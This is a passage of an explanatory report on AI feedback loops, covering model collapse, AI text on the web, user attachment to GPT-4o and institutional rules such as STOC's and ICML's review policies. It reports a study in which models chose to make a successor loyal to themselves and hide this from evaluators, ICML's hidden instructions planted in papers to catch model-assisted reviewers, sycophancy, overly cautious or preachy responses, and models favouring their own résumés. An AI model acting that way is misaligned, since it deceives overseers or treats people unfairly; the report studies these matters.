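| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| Only in English | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |

A site is central if many other central sites link to it. The top group has about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The bottom group is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

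Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions. The main detector in the study, an open version of a program called Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when AI had written almost nothing on the web. On pages that mix English with another language it flagged 28.5%. It also misses AI text, catching about 72% of it in a large English test collection and 36% in other languages. Anyone who knows both rates can correct the raw count:

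true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the detector flags 27% of English pages. The corrected share is then (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 33%. If it flags 37% of mixed-language pages, the corrected share is only about 20%. Visokay and colleagues build this correction into a larger statistical model, with false-alarm rates that vary by language, page length and kind of site.

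The detection rate is the less reliable of the correction's two inputs, because nobody has a labelled sample of AI text from the web. It ranged from 66% to 100% across the English test collections, which would change the 33% above to 37% at the lowest rate or 24% at the highest. A second detector, added as a check, did barely better than chance on web pages. The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore probably too narrow. The contrast between .com and .gov pages is more reliable, since the same detection rate applies to both.

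The share of a training set that contains AI text can also differ from the estimated quarter of web pages. The estimate counts a page once, whether AI wrote all of it or polished one paragraph, and it leaves out very short pages and most social media. Developers remove duplicates and poor pages, give some sites more weight, and add books and code. They also keep old crawls, which contain less AI text. If a developer took pages evenly from the period since January 2019, the growth rates above imply that only about 6% would contain AI text. The share in training can also be higher than on the web, because developers add generated text on purpose, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

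### How a rare word disappears

Chance alone can start model collapse. Suppose people use "mizzle", a rare word for very fine rain, in one of every 100 weather reports. A model learns this rate exactly and writes 100 new reports, and the next model trains only on those.

1. Each new report has a 99% chance of not containing the word. The chance that all 100 lack it is 0.99^100, or 37%.
2. If they all lack it, the next model can't learn the word, and neither can any model after that.
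3. If the word survives, it faces the same risk again. Even if luck has doubled it to two reports, it still has a 13% chance of vanishing in the next round.

After two rounds the word has disappeared in 53% of cases, and after ten in more than 80%. Its average share over many repetitions stays at 1%, because it becomes common in a few of them, so the process isn't biased against it. But words that disappear can't return, and those that remain can still disappear in later rounds. If the rounds continue for long enough, every report uses the same word for rain, and the chance that this word is "mizzle" is 1%, its original share.

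More data helps, but rarer words can still be lost. With 1,000 reports per round, the chance of losing "mizzle" in the first round falls to about 1 in 23,000. But a word that people use once in 1,000 reports then has a 37% chance of being lost in that round, the same as "mizzle" had originally.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this argument widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which rare content disappears, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They also describe two sources of error besides chance. A model may be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, and the training method may favour some patterns over others.

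One experiment used OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. Each model wrote a replacement for the whole data set in short blocks, and the next model trained on it. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Models that trained on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. When each round included a random 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

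This was an extreme test because it discarded most or all of the human text and because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Beam search removes unusual wording that random sampling might have kept.

### Keeping the old data

Developers don't throw away the web when they train a new model, and this changes the result a great deal. Suppose each round adds one unit of random error. If new text replaces the old, the errors add up, and the tenth model has ten units. If the developer keeps everything, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data. Its error gets a tenth of the weight, which adds a hundredth of a unit to the squared error. The total after ten rounds is

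1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55

and it never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds follow. The calculation applies to simple linear models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, cite later work that extends the limit to many others.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions of model collapse depend on machine-written text replacing the earlier training data. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. The table lists these definitions beside the paper's own forecasts for large models.

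| What counts as collapse | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A sharp rise in error | Unlikely |
| Any rise in error | None given |
| Error that grows without limit | Unlikely |
| Variety that shrinks to nothing | Extremely far off |
| Extra data that helps less than before | Possible |
| Whole types of content that vanish or blur together | Some loss, extent unknown |
| Rare content that vanishes | Some loss, extent unknown |
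| New content unlike anything in the real data | None given |

Researchers who define collapse differently have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while another team counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

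The phrase "extremely far off" comes from the sampling example, in which the expected number of rounds before all the text becomes identical is proportional to the amount of data per round and to its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with data on the scale of the public web, people could train trillions of models before that happened. This is reassuring only about the end state, since the word "mizzle" can vanish in the first round. Koyejo, a co-author, warned in Communications of the ACM that groups that make up a small part of the data could disappear in the same way, and said that researchers had hardly studied this.

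Generated text can also make training less efficient without causing collapse. In the same article, Yunzhen Feng of New York University says that carelessly mixing it into training data slows the improvement developers get from more data. They can still reach the same performance, but they need more data and computing power.

### Why some data sets lose more

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran chains of 20 small models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model trained on a sample from a growing pool of texts, and its output was then added to the pool along with new human texts. For one set of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the added texts. The losses were larger at an eighth and larger again at a quarter, but about equal at every share from a half upwards. A set of tweets by US senators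 lost little at any share.

To find out why, the researchers divided four of their data sets into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Losses tended to be larger where the human texts were longer or more varied in wording, and smaller where the texts were better written or covered more varied subjects. These are correlations, so a property such as length may stand in for something the researchers didn't measure.

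The finding with the clearest practical use is that, in chains trained on all three sources together, the properties of one source rarely affected what happened to another. Only 3 of 21 significant relationships crossed between sources. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's forum-style output is healthy because its encyclopedia-style output is.

Political lean also shifted. Chains that started from strongly left-wing or right-wing senators' tweets drifted towards the centre. Moderately left-wing chains moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones crossed over to the left. All the models had under two billion weights, and nobody chose which outputs to publish, whereas people do on the real web.

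### How fast new human text corrects an error

Keeping old data limits the damage from chance. New human text can do something else, which is to correct an error that the first model already has. Hardt works out how quickly in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If each new model matches its training data exactly, then

next model = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × current model

where λ is the share of generated text. (It has nothing to do with the earlier uses of λ, but it acts just like the feedback strength β.) After t rounds, λ^t of the initial error remains. Suppose the first model never uses "mizzle", while people use it in 1% of reports. With 90% generated text, 0.9^10 or 35% of the error is left after ten rounds, so the model uses the word in 0.65% of reports.

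The correction is much slower if every round also keeps all earlier data, because the pool still contains everything the faulty models wrote. The right-hand column of the table applies when the first data set is as large as each later addition.

| Generated share of new text | Error left after ten rounds, new text only | Error left after ten rounds, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 34% |
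| 90% | 35% | 81% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% |

This is consistent with the case for keeping old data, because the two results concern different errors. Old human text protects a model against random losses, but an old pool that already lacks a word or repeats a mistake dilutes the new text that would correct the problem. A developer should therefore keep its old human text and be much more willing to discard old generated text.

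Human text can correct the error even if its share of the training data shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly. The error still goes to zero if the share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of the error remains permanently if the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

Hardt's theory leaves out sampling error, which causes the collapse in the weather reports. It assumes unlimited data at every round, so a model that uses "mizzle" 1% of the time produces a training set that uses it exactly 1% of the time. Even with λ = 1, meaning no human text, the model stays the same. Real training sets are finite, so how often rare content appears in them depends partly on chance.

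Suppose people write ten of every 100 reports, and in each round there is a 10% chance that at least one of those ten contains "mizzle". If the word has vanished, it takes about ten rounds on average to come back, and it may soon vanish again. Human text makes the loss temporary, but users of a particular version of the model may still find the word missing.

### Bias from the most probable answer

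A rare word can also disappear without chance if the model always gives the most common answer. Taori and Hashimoto, whose example of nurses and doctors showed this for photo labels, also proved a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Let δ be the gap between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in the data it trained on. Suppose each round adds m human examples and k examples from the model. If the gap doesn't widen as the data set grows, the added bias never exceeds

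δ × (m + k) / m

With four model-made examples for each human one, the limit is five times the gap. With equal numbers it is twice the gap.

In an experiment with pictures, half of which showed dogs, the gap was small. After about 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved because it had more data. A second experiment looked at activities mostly pictured with women, who appeared in 70% of the images. The initial model already labelled 90% as female, a gap of 20 points. A limit of five times that gap is 100 points, which rules nothing out, and after 16 rounds the model labelled 97% as female.

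For text, the growth of bias depended heavily on how the model chose words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences in two ways and counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. When the model drew words at random according to their probabilities, leaving out the least likely, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeds a tighter version of the limit that accounts for the number of rounds. The share of toxic completions under beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, compared with 23% in the human text. Bias can therefore grow in a direction that many people would welcome, and a developer who checks only for harm would miss it.

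### Models that train on each other's text

The web contains text from many companies' models, so a feedback loop can pass through a competitor's model. Vu and colleagues simulated this with two copies of a small Llama model. One trained on science questions, the other on school mathematics, and both on the same collection of books. Over 15 rounds, each copy trained on a mixture of its original data and text that both copies had written. The table shows each copy's loss on mathematics (lower is better) and how similar the two copies' answers were on the science material (1 is the maximum).

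| Generated text in each round | Mathematics model's loss | Science model's loss | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Half | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 0.73 → 0.88 |
| All | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.73 → 0.86 |

When half the training text was generated, the science model became much better at predicting answers to mathematics problems it had never trained on, and the mathematics model's performance barely declined. The generated text had passed the mathematics model's specialism to the science model, but it also made the two models' answers more alike. When all the text was generated, the mathematics model became clearly worse at mathematics.

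The set-up favours both effects, because each model wrote its texts in response to prompts from its own specialist data and the later rounds added no new human text. On the real web, a specialism would be a tiny part of what models publish. Still, the experiment complicates the advice of Yarin Gal, a co-author of the 2024 collapse paper, who says in Communications of the ACM that companies should avoid training on text they generated themselves. A company that followed this advice perfectly would still train on its competitors' text. Its models would benefit somewhat but become less independent of its competitors' models. That matters when one company's model judges another's, since similar models may share mistakes.

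### Training text about AI

The web contains descriptions of how AI systems behave, in news reports, science fiction, safety research and users' accounts of their chats. Researchers suspect that a model can learn from this text how an AI is supposed to act. By 2025 they were using the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown make later systems more likely to do the same.

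Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They then described a situation to each model and offered two actions, one of which served an AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. In one situation, the model could make its successor loyal to itself and hide this from evaluators. They based one set of these questions on articles and podcasts and another on textbooks. The documents they added to the training text, about 1% of the total, described AI systems only in situations like those in the first set.

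| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| With extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to questions that no document had covered. Adding more bad examples made little difference, perhaps because the web already contains plenty. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer can try this without repeating all of pretraining. Average performance on seven standard tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

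The differences shrank after supervised fine-tuning and preference training but didn't disappear. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, so training on bad examples doesn't always produce a worse model. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and others, which reported that a model can be easier to train out of a bad behaviour when it has learned more about it.

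These results are answers to multiple-choice questions, and thousands of documents described the right choice for each question in the first set. A model could learn which answer people expect of an AI but not act that way when it has tools and a task to finish. The error bars show variation across wordings of the questions, not across repeated training runs.

The experiments show that text about AI affects a model's choices. A model's behaviour also changes what people write about AI, which completes the loop. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) claims that this is already happening, and that the default character of chatbots increasingly reflects what users wrote about earlier ones. Jokes about "MechaHitler" reached Grok 4's answers this way, through web search. Nobody has measured how strongly such text affects later models through pretraining. Developers can add examples of good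 behaviour to the training data without that measurement, and without asking anyone to stop writing about bad behaviour.

### What a developer can do

Text reliably dated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the safest reference data. The date should come from the archive's copy, because a site's owner can rewrite a page and leave the old date on it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies already hold such text. But it contains no later events, products or slang, and a model that relied on it would be poor at recognising how people write now.

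For newer text, the best evidence of whether a model wrote it is a record of its origin. A provider can store its model's outputs and search crawled pages for them. Taori and Hashimoto suggest watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. Both methods find text only from participating providers, and both can miss text that has been thoroughly rewritten. Records work better inside an organisation, where software such as the garden-tool retailer's save button can add them automatically.

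When there is no record of whether a person or a model wrote a page, a developer may use a detector. Visokay and colleagues report rates that can be used to estimate how the open Pangram model would classify 100,000 pages of each kind.

| Kind of page | AI share before | Human pages removed | AI pages missed | AI share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only English | 33% | 3,000 | 9,200 | 13% |
| English and another language | 20% | 22,700 | 5,700 | 9% |
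| No English | 17% | Almost none | 10,800 | 12% |

The filter leaves much of the AI text in every group and removes more than a quarter of the human pages in the mixed-language group. The false alarms also cluster on particular sites, apparently because the detector reacts to their page templates. A developer could therefore delete a small community's website because of its layout and lose the rare content it was trying to protect. Detectors are much better suited to estimating how much AI text a collection contains than to deciding which pages to remove.

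Filtering by quality doesn't require knowing whether a person or a model wrote a text. It removes bad human text and keeps good AI text, and people already do some of it when they decide what to post. Feng has used models to score generated text by the probability they assign to its wording, and dropped the text with low scores. Rare wording is also improbable, so such a filter could favor common wording, as beam search does. As with user-selected outputs, the selection changes the mix even if every chosen text is good. A developer can check for this by keeping a list of several thousand rare words, facts and dialects and counting how many remain after filtering.

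The last option is to pay people for new text. Researchers at Epoch AI, quoted in Communications of the ACM, predicted that developers would run out of new human text to train on between 2026 and 2032, so the price is likely to rise. In Kovač's results, text from one area did little for another, so it may be best to buy text in the areas where a model's output is deteriorating. Paid writers can also use chatbots, so contracts would have to address that.

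The content of the human text a developer buys matters at least as much as the amount. In Hardt's formula, that content determines where the model ends up, while the share of human text affects only how fast it gets there. Even a small share can therefore, over enough rounds, set the habits of a model that trains mostly on its own writing. If all ten human reports in each hundred came from a part of England where people use "mizzle" in one report out of ten, the word would almost never vanish for long, but the model would gradually come to use it ten times as often as people in the country as a whole.

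## Setting rules for a model whose use keeps changing

A developer that pays people for new text can forbid them from using chatbots. Some writers will obey, but others will use a chatbot anyway and disguise its wording. The developer may receive machine-written text that is harder to recognise than it would be without the rule.

Rules are part of the feedback loop because people adapt to them. Use of a model reveals a problem, a provider or an institution changes a rule, and people change what they do. Their new behaviour changes the model's inputs or training data. Fybish and Susnjak describe a form of this called strategic classification, in which people who know how a decision is made change whatever it depends on. For instance, a job applicant can improve a cover letter without becoming better at the job. Once many applicants do this, employers learn less from the letters and need another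 way to choose.

### Writing a rule that expects a response

A hypothetical foundation gives 40 grants a year for repairs to village halls. It used to receive 200 applications, and a clear description of the work usually meant that a hall's committee had planned it. This year it received 500, almost all of them clear, because committees had asked chatbots to write them. The foundation uses a language model to rank applications by comparing them with past winners. If it adds this year's winners to the comparison, the model may rank applications in the chatbots' style even higher next year. The trustees could write a new rule in four steps.

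1. Name the behaviour that the rule responds to. "Misuse of AI" is too vague to check. The trustees telephone 30 applicants chosen at random and find that 12 can't say who would do the repairs. The problem is therefore applications for unplanned work, whoever wrote them.
2. Predict how people will adapt. If the trustees ban chatbots, honest committees will lose a useful aid and others will hide it. If they ask for a builder's quote, most committees will have to plan the repairs to get one, which is what the trustees want. A few may forge quotes, and remote villages may struggle to find a builder.
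3. Set a review date. Applications arrive once a year, so the trustees will learn little before the next round closes. They schedule the review for the following month and keep new winners out of the assistant's collection until then.
4. Decide in advance what evidence would reverse the rule. The trustees will telephone another 30 applicants and drop the rule if more than six have no plan, or if applications from remote villages fall by a third. If the quotes make no difference, chance alone would still produce six or fewer about 2% of the time.

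The last step is easy to skip, but without it the trustees could read almost any result as support for the rule. They would say the rule was working if applications fell, and that it was needed more than ever if applications rose.

### What providers have changed

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, after reports of users with delusions, OpenAI extended the document's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. In a new section, it also asked models to support people's ties to others and not to encourage emotional dependence. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that such guidance helps users only if the company checks that its models follow it.

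In September 2025 Anthropic relaxed the ban on campaign and lobbying content in its usage policy, because users had complained that the ban also blocked policy research and civic education. If people respond by writing more about politics with Claude, political conversations will make up a larger share of the material that Anthropic can collect for training. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this has happened.

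Terms that let users refuse training can change the data less visibly. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, the people who keep their chats out of training may differ from those who allow it. Suppose half of 1,000 users prefer candid answers and half prefer praise. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second refuse, the company can train on 300 users who prefer candour and 400 who prefer praise. Users who prefer candour then make up 43% of those in the training data instead of 50%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The real bias could just as easily favour candour. A provider could estimate it by surveying both people who refused and people who agreed.

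### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the sycophancy episode in April. Many users objected, some in the language of bereavement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who said they had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. Others complained that the new model reasoned badly. People in both groups asked to be able to choose the old model.

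Protests continued under the hashtag #keep4o after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces them to two kinds of dependence. Some users had built their work around the model, and others felt a personal bond with it. It also finds that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a public campaign about fairness and autonomy. Of the roughly 57,000 campaign posts that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) could classify by theme, 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, 11% concerned the campaign itself, and 10% dealt with users' rights and the governance of AI. These figures describe only people who chose to post, and users who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to join in.

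On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had liked the model's warmth. It wrote that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

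The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), GPT-4o had come back only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. A small share of users can still include serious cases, and the number of people who use a model doesn't show how much each of them depends on it.

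OpenAI has documented that protests affected both its rules and its later models, but not how the feedback entered training, or whether it entered through the system prompt instead. The evidence that GPT-4o's manner led users to become attached comes from what users wrote about themselves, and no one has measured whether its warmer successors create new attachments. If all of these effects are real, the loop protects whichever manner people grow attached to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model wanting anything, because its users are the ones who act. The provider then finds it hardest to withdraw the models people depend on most.

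OpenAI handled the second removal differently, giving two weeks' notice and having substitutes in place. It also left GPT-4o available to software developers, so determined users could still reach it through another company's app. Safeguards that exist only in ChatGPT, such as its system for guessing which users are under 18, would not apply there.

GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Meanwhile complaints had shifted. In January OpenAI promised to deal with "overly cautious or preachy responses", and its *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 3 March that cut caveats and changed the tone in response to feedback. Within a year, the company had corrected a model for flattery, its successors for coldness and later ones for preaching. This may be a damping loop that overshoots, with each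 correction provoking the next complaint. Or different users may have complained each time, in which case no single tone would have satisfied them all.

### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

Institutions that receive AI-written work can't retrain the model, so they can only change what they ask of people. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of its last two editions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared that there would be too many papers to discuss properly, and that authors would give talks without being able to answer basic questions.

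For 2027, STOC limits each person to five submissions. Papers and their authors' names are public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors must disclose substantial use. At least one author of each paper must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the work. The organisers aimed these rules at authors who don't understand their papers, which a recorded talk can reveal, without restricting which tools they use.

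Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, predicted some of the responses in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). The limit of five could hurt students whose adviser writes many papers. Because rivals can read a public submission at once, some authors might hold papers back or use AI to work out the extensions first. He thought the talk would discourage people who produce papers from a few prompts, since a convincing fake video was still too expensive. He worried about authors who aren't native speakers of English, and hoped that reviewers would judge the paper rather than the talk. But under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch a talk and may reject a paper because of a poor one without considering the paper's technical merits.

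STOC's public list of submissions showed 1,665 papers the day after the 2 November 2026 deadline, about twice the earlier number and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. Some may have dropped out since, because STOC treats a paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn.

The total doesn't show whether the rules reduced submissions, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. By the committee's figures, submissions had risen by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and had tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. These are only rough comparisons, since STOC's deadline was later and its authors may have had better tools. The limit of five also doesn't stop a first-time submitter from sending a single paper written by AI.

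Two more useful numbers would be the share of papers that authors withdrew because they couldn't or wouldn't record a talk, and the share that reviewers rejected because the speaker didn't understand the result. Collecting the second requires people to watch the talks. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 talks last almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if only one person watches each talk.

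The rules could also affect later models. Any developer that collects text from the web can obtain public submissions, including those that reviewers later reject as wrong. Authors' statements about their use of AI could help developers decide which papers to exclude from training data. This effect on later models is an inference. AI's contribution to the growth in submissions is also an inference, though the committee's experience makes it plausible.

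The committee calls its rules experiments and promises to learn from them, but in its explanation it doesn't name a result that would lead it to drop a rule. The chairs of FOCS, another theory conference, have at least set a date, giving researchers until 4 January 2027 to say how the review process should change (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*). The chairs will publish a summary of the answers but aren't bound by them.

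### When a model reads what a model wrote

In hiring, researchers have measured how both applicants and employers respond. On 19 April 2023, the job site Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter for a specific job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs between January and September 2023. They scored each letter by how closely its wording matched the job description. After the launch, members used the button for about 17% of letters.

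Before the launch, letters that matched the job more closely were more likely to get a reply from the employer. After the launch, this correlation fell by 52%. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site. It also affected letters written without the button, since employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Employers turned to evidence that is harder to fake, and the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs on the site, rose by 22%.

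The evidence is strongest for the first link, that the button led to more closely tailored letters, because Cui and colleagues could compare members who had the button with members who didn't. The evidence that employers changed their behaviour comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so other tools may have contributed. Employers' response weakens the loop, because applicants gain less from a tailored letter once employers give it less weight. But it makes things harder for newcomers, who have no past jobs to show. The study found no change in overall hiring or pay.

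If a model reads the applications, the response may be the opposite. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots became common, then asked the models to choose between the versions. Even when content quality was held constant, the larger models strongly preferred their own. On the study's measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

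This could put pressure on applicants. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 places on a shortlist, and using the employer's model makes someone 40% more likely to get one.

| Applicants who use the model | Chance for a user | Chance for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.0% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| 90 | 20.6% | 14.7% |
| All | 20.0% | – |

As more applicants use the model, those who don't use it fall further behind. When everyone uses it, nobody has an advantage, but all the résumés follow one model's style. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring. They measured the models' preference, simulated its effect on shortlists and inferred the rest. Nobody has shown that applicants discover which model an employer uses and switch to it. Applicants may not need to switch, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent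 preference for their own résumés over those of other models. All the models tested are now old.

An employer can reduce a screening model's preference for résumés it wrote itself over those written by humans. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote a résumé, or having smaller models vote alongside it, cut this preference by 17% to 63%. Unlike a ban on AI-written résumés, these measures work whether or not applicants obey the rules.

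### Two rules for peer review

In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026, as an experiment, it kept the ban for some reviewers and let others use a model to help them understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Authors could require the ban for their papers, but any who also served as reviewers then had to be willing to follow it themselves. For 29% of papers, authors required the ban.

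In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly selected a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and moved them to the ban.

| Result | Ban | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
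| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 59% | 37% |

The choice of rule made almost no difference to which papers ICML accepted. Reviews were about 7% longer under the looser rule, and the senior reviewers who supervise the process rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference in ratings.

This doesn't show that AI has no influence on reviewers' judgement, because many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. Under the looser rule, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The true rates may be higher, because the survey left out reviewers ICML had caught, and those with awards for good work were more likely to respond.

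The fewer reviewers the rule affected, the larger the influence the experiment could have missed. A second comparison used papers that had reviews under both rules, with reviewers assigned to a rule at random. The difference in average scores was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.07. The detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. If only those additional 13 in every 100 reviews differed in their use of AI, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about half a point per review (0.07/0.13). In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers reported using a model under the ban and 91.5% under the looser rule. With a gap that wide, an effect above about a tenth of a point would probably have shown. Neither measure is reliable, since detectors often flag human text that a model has only polished, and reviewers may not admit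 to using a model.

ICML also hid instructions in each paper under the ban that told a model to put two particular phrases into its answer. If a review contained both phrases, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model. The organisers identified 398 offenders who were also authors and rejected 497 of their papers. Yet the trap flagged only 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below what the survey suggests, because it catches only people who upload the file and copy enough of the answer. Respondents called it "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models can get around it. An institution that uses the same trap next year will probably catch fewer people, but that would not show that fewer are breaking the rule.

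Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they didn't know what the limit was. The rules left large gaps. For example, 41% of reviewers under the looser rule used a model to check whether a paper was technically correct, which the rule neither allowed nor forbade. Of the reviewers who used no model, 62% said one reason was to follow the rules. The ban therefore changed behaviour, but mostly among people willing to follow it. Kim and colleagues recommend concrete examples of allowed and forbidden use, a form where reviewers can report their model use without embarrassment, and fewer papers per reviewer.

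ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so they can become training data for models. A model trained on them could learn how reviewers write from reviews that a model partly wrote. The experiment didn't examine whether this happens, but it showed that an institution can assign a rule at random while the rule is in use, and learn far more than STOC can from a single total.

### The European clause on feedback loops

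Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops by name. A provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn after it goes on the market must reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

The clause applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines as those used for certain listed purposes or forming part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The listed purposes include filtering job applications, so the clause would clearly cover a résumé screener that adjusts itself every night to recruiters' decisions. It would normally not cover a general chatbot that praises a plan for a bakery, however strongly users' ratings shape the chatbot. The provider bears the duty, but a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can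 legally become its provider.

Periodic retraining is harder to classify. Suppose a company sells a résumé screener with fixed weights and replaces it every six months with a version trained on the employers' latest decisions. On a narrow reading, no version learns after its release, so the clause doesn't apply. On a broader reading, the product as a whole keeps learning in steps, and a biased shortlist can influence the next version just as it would influence a screener that learns every night. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", but the purpose of the clause favours the broader reading. It is also unclear whether the clause applies to a screener whose weights never change but which keeps notes on past candidates and reads them later.

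Even under the narrow reading, the company would still have to comply with the rest of the Act. Frik and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on them throughout their lifetime, and such monitoring could reveal a loop. A new version may also need a new assessment if it changes the system in ways not foreseen in the original one. A provider that retrains twice a year would be wise to plan as if the clause applied, by recording which decisions its own rankings influenced and keeping some decisions that they did not influence.

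None of this is binding yet. High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California acted sooner on a narrower problem. In October 2025, after parents sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, the state adopted SB 243, which regulates chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide, including referring users to crisis services, and must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it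 isn't human and that they should take a break.

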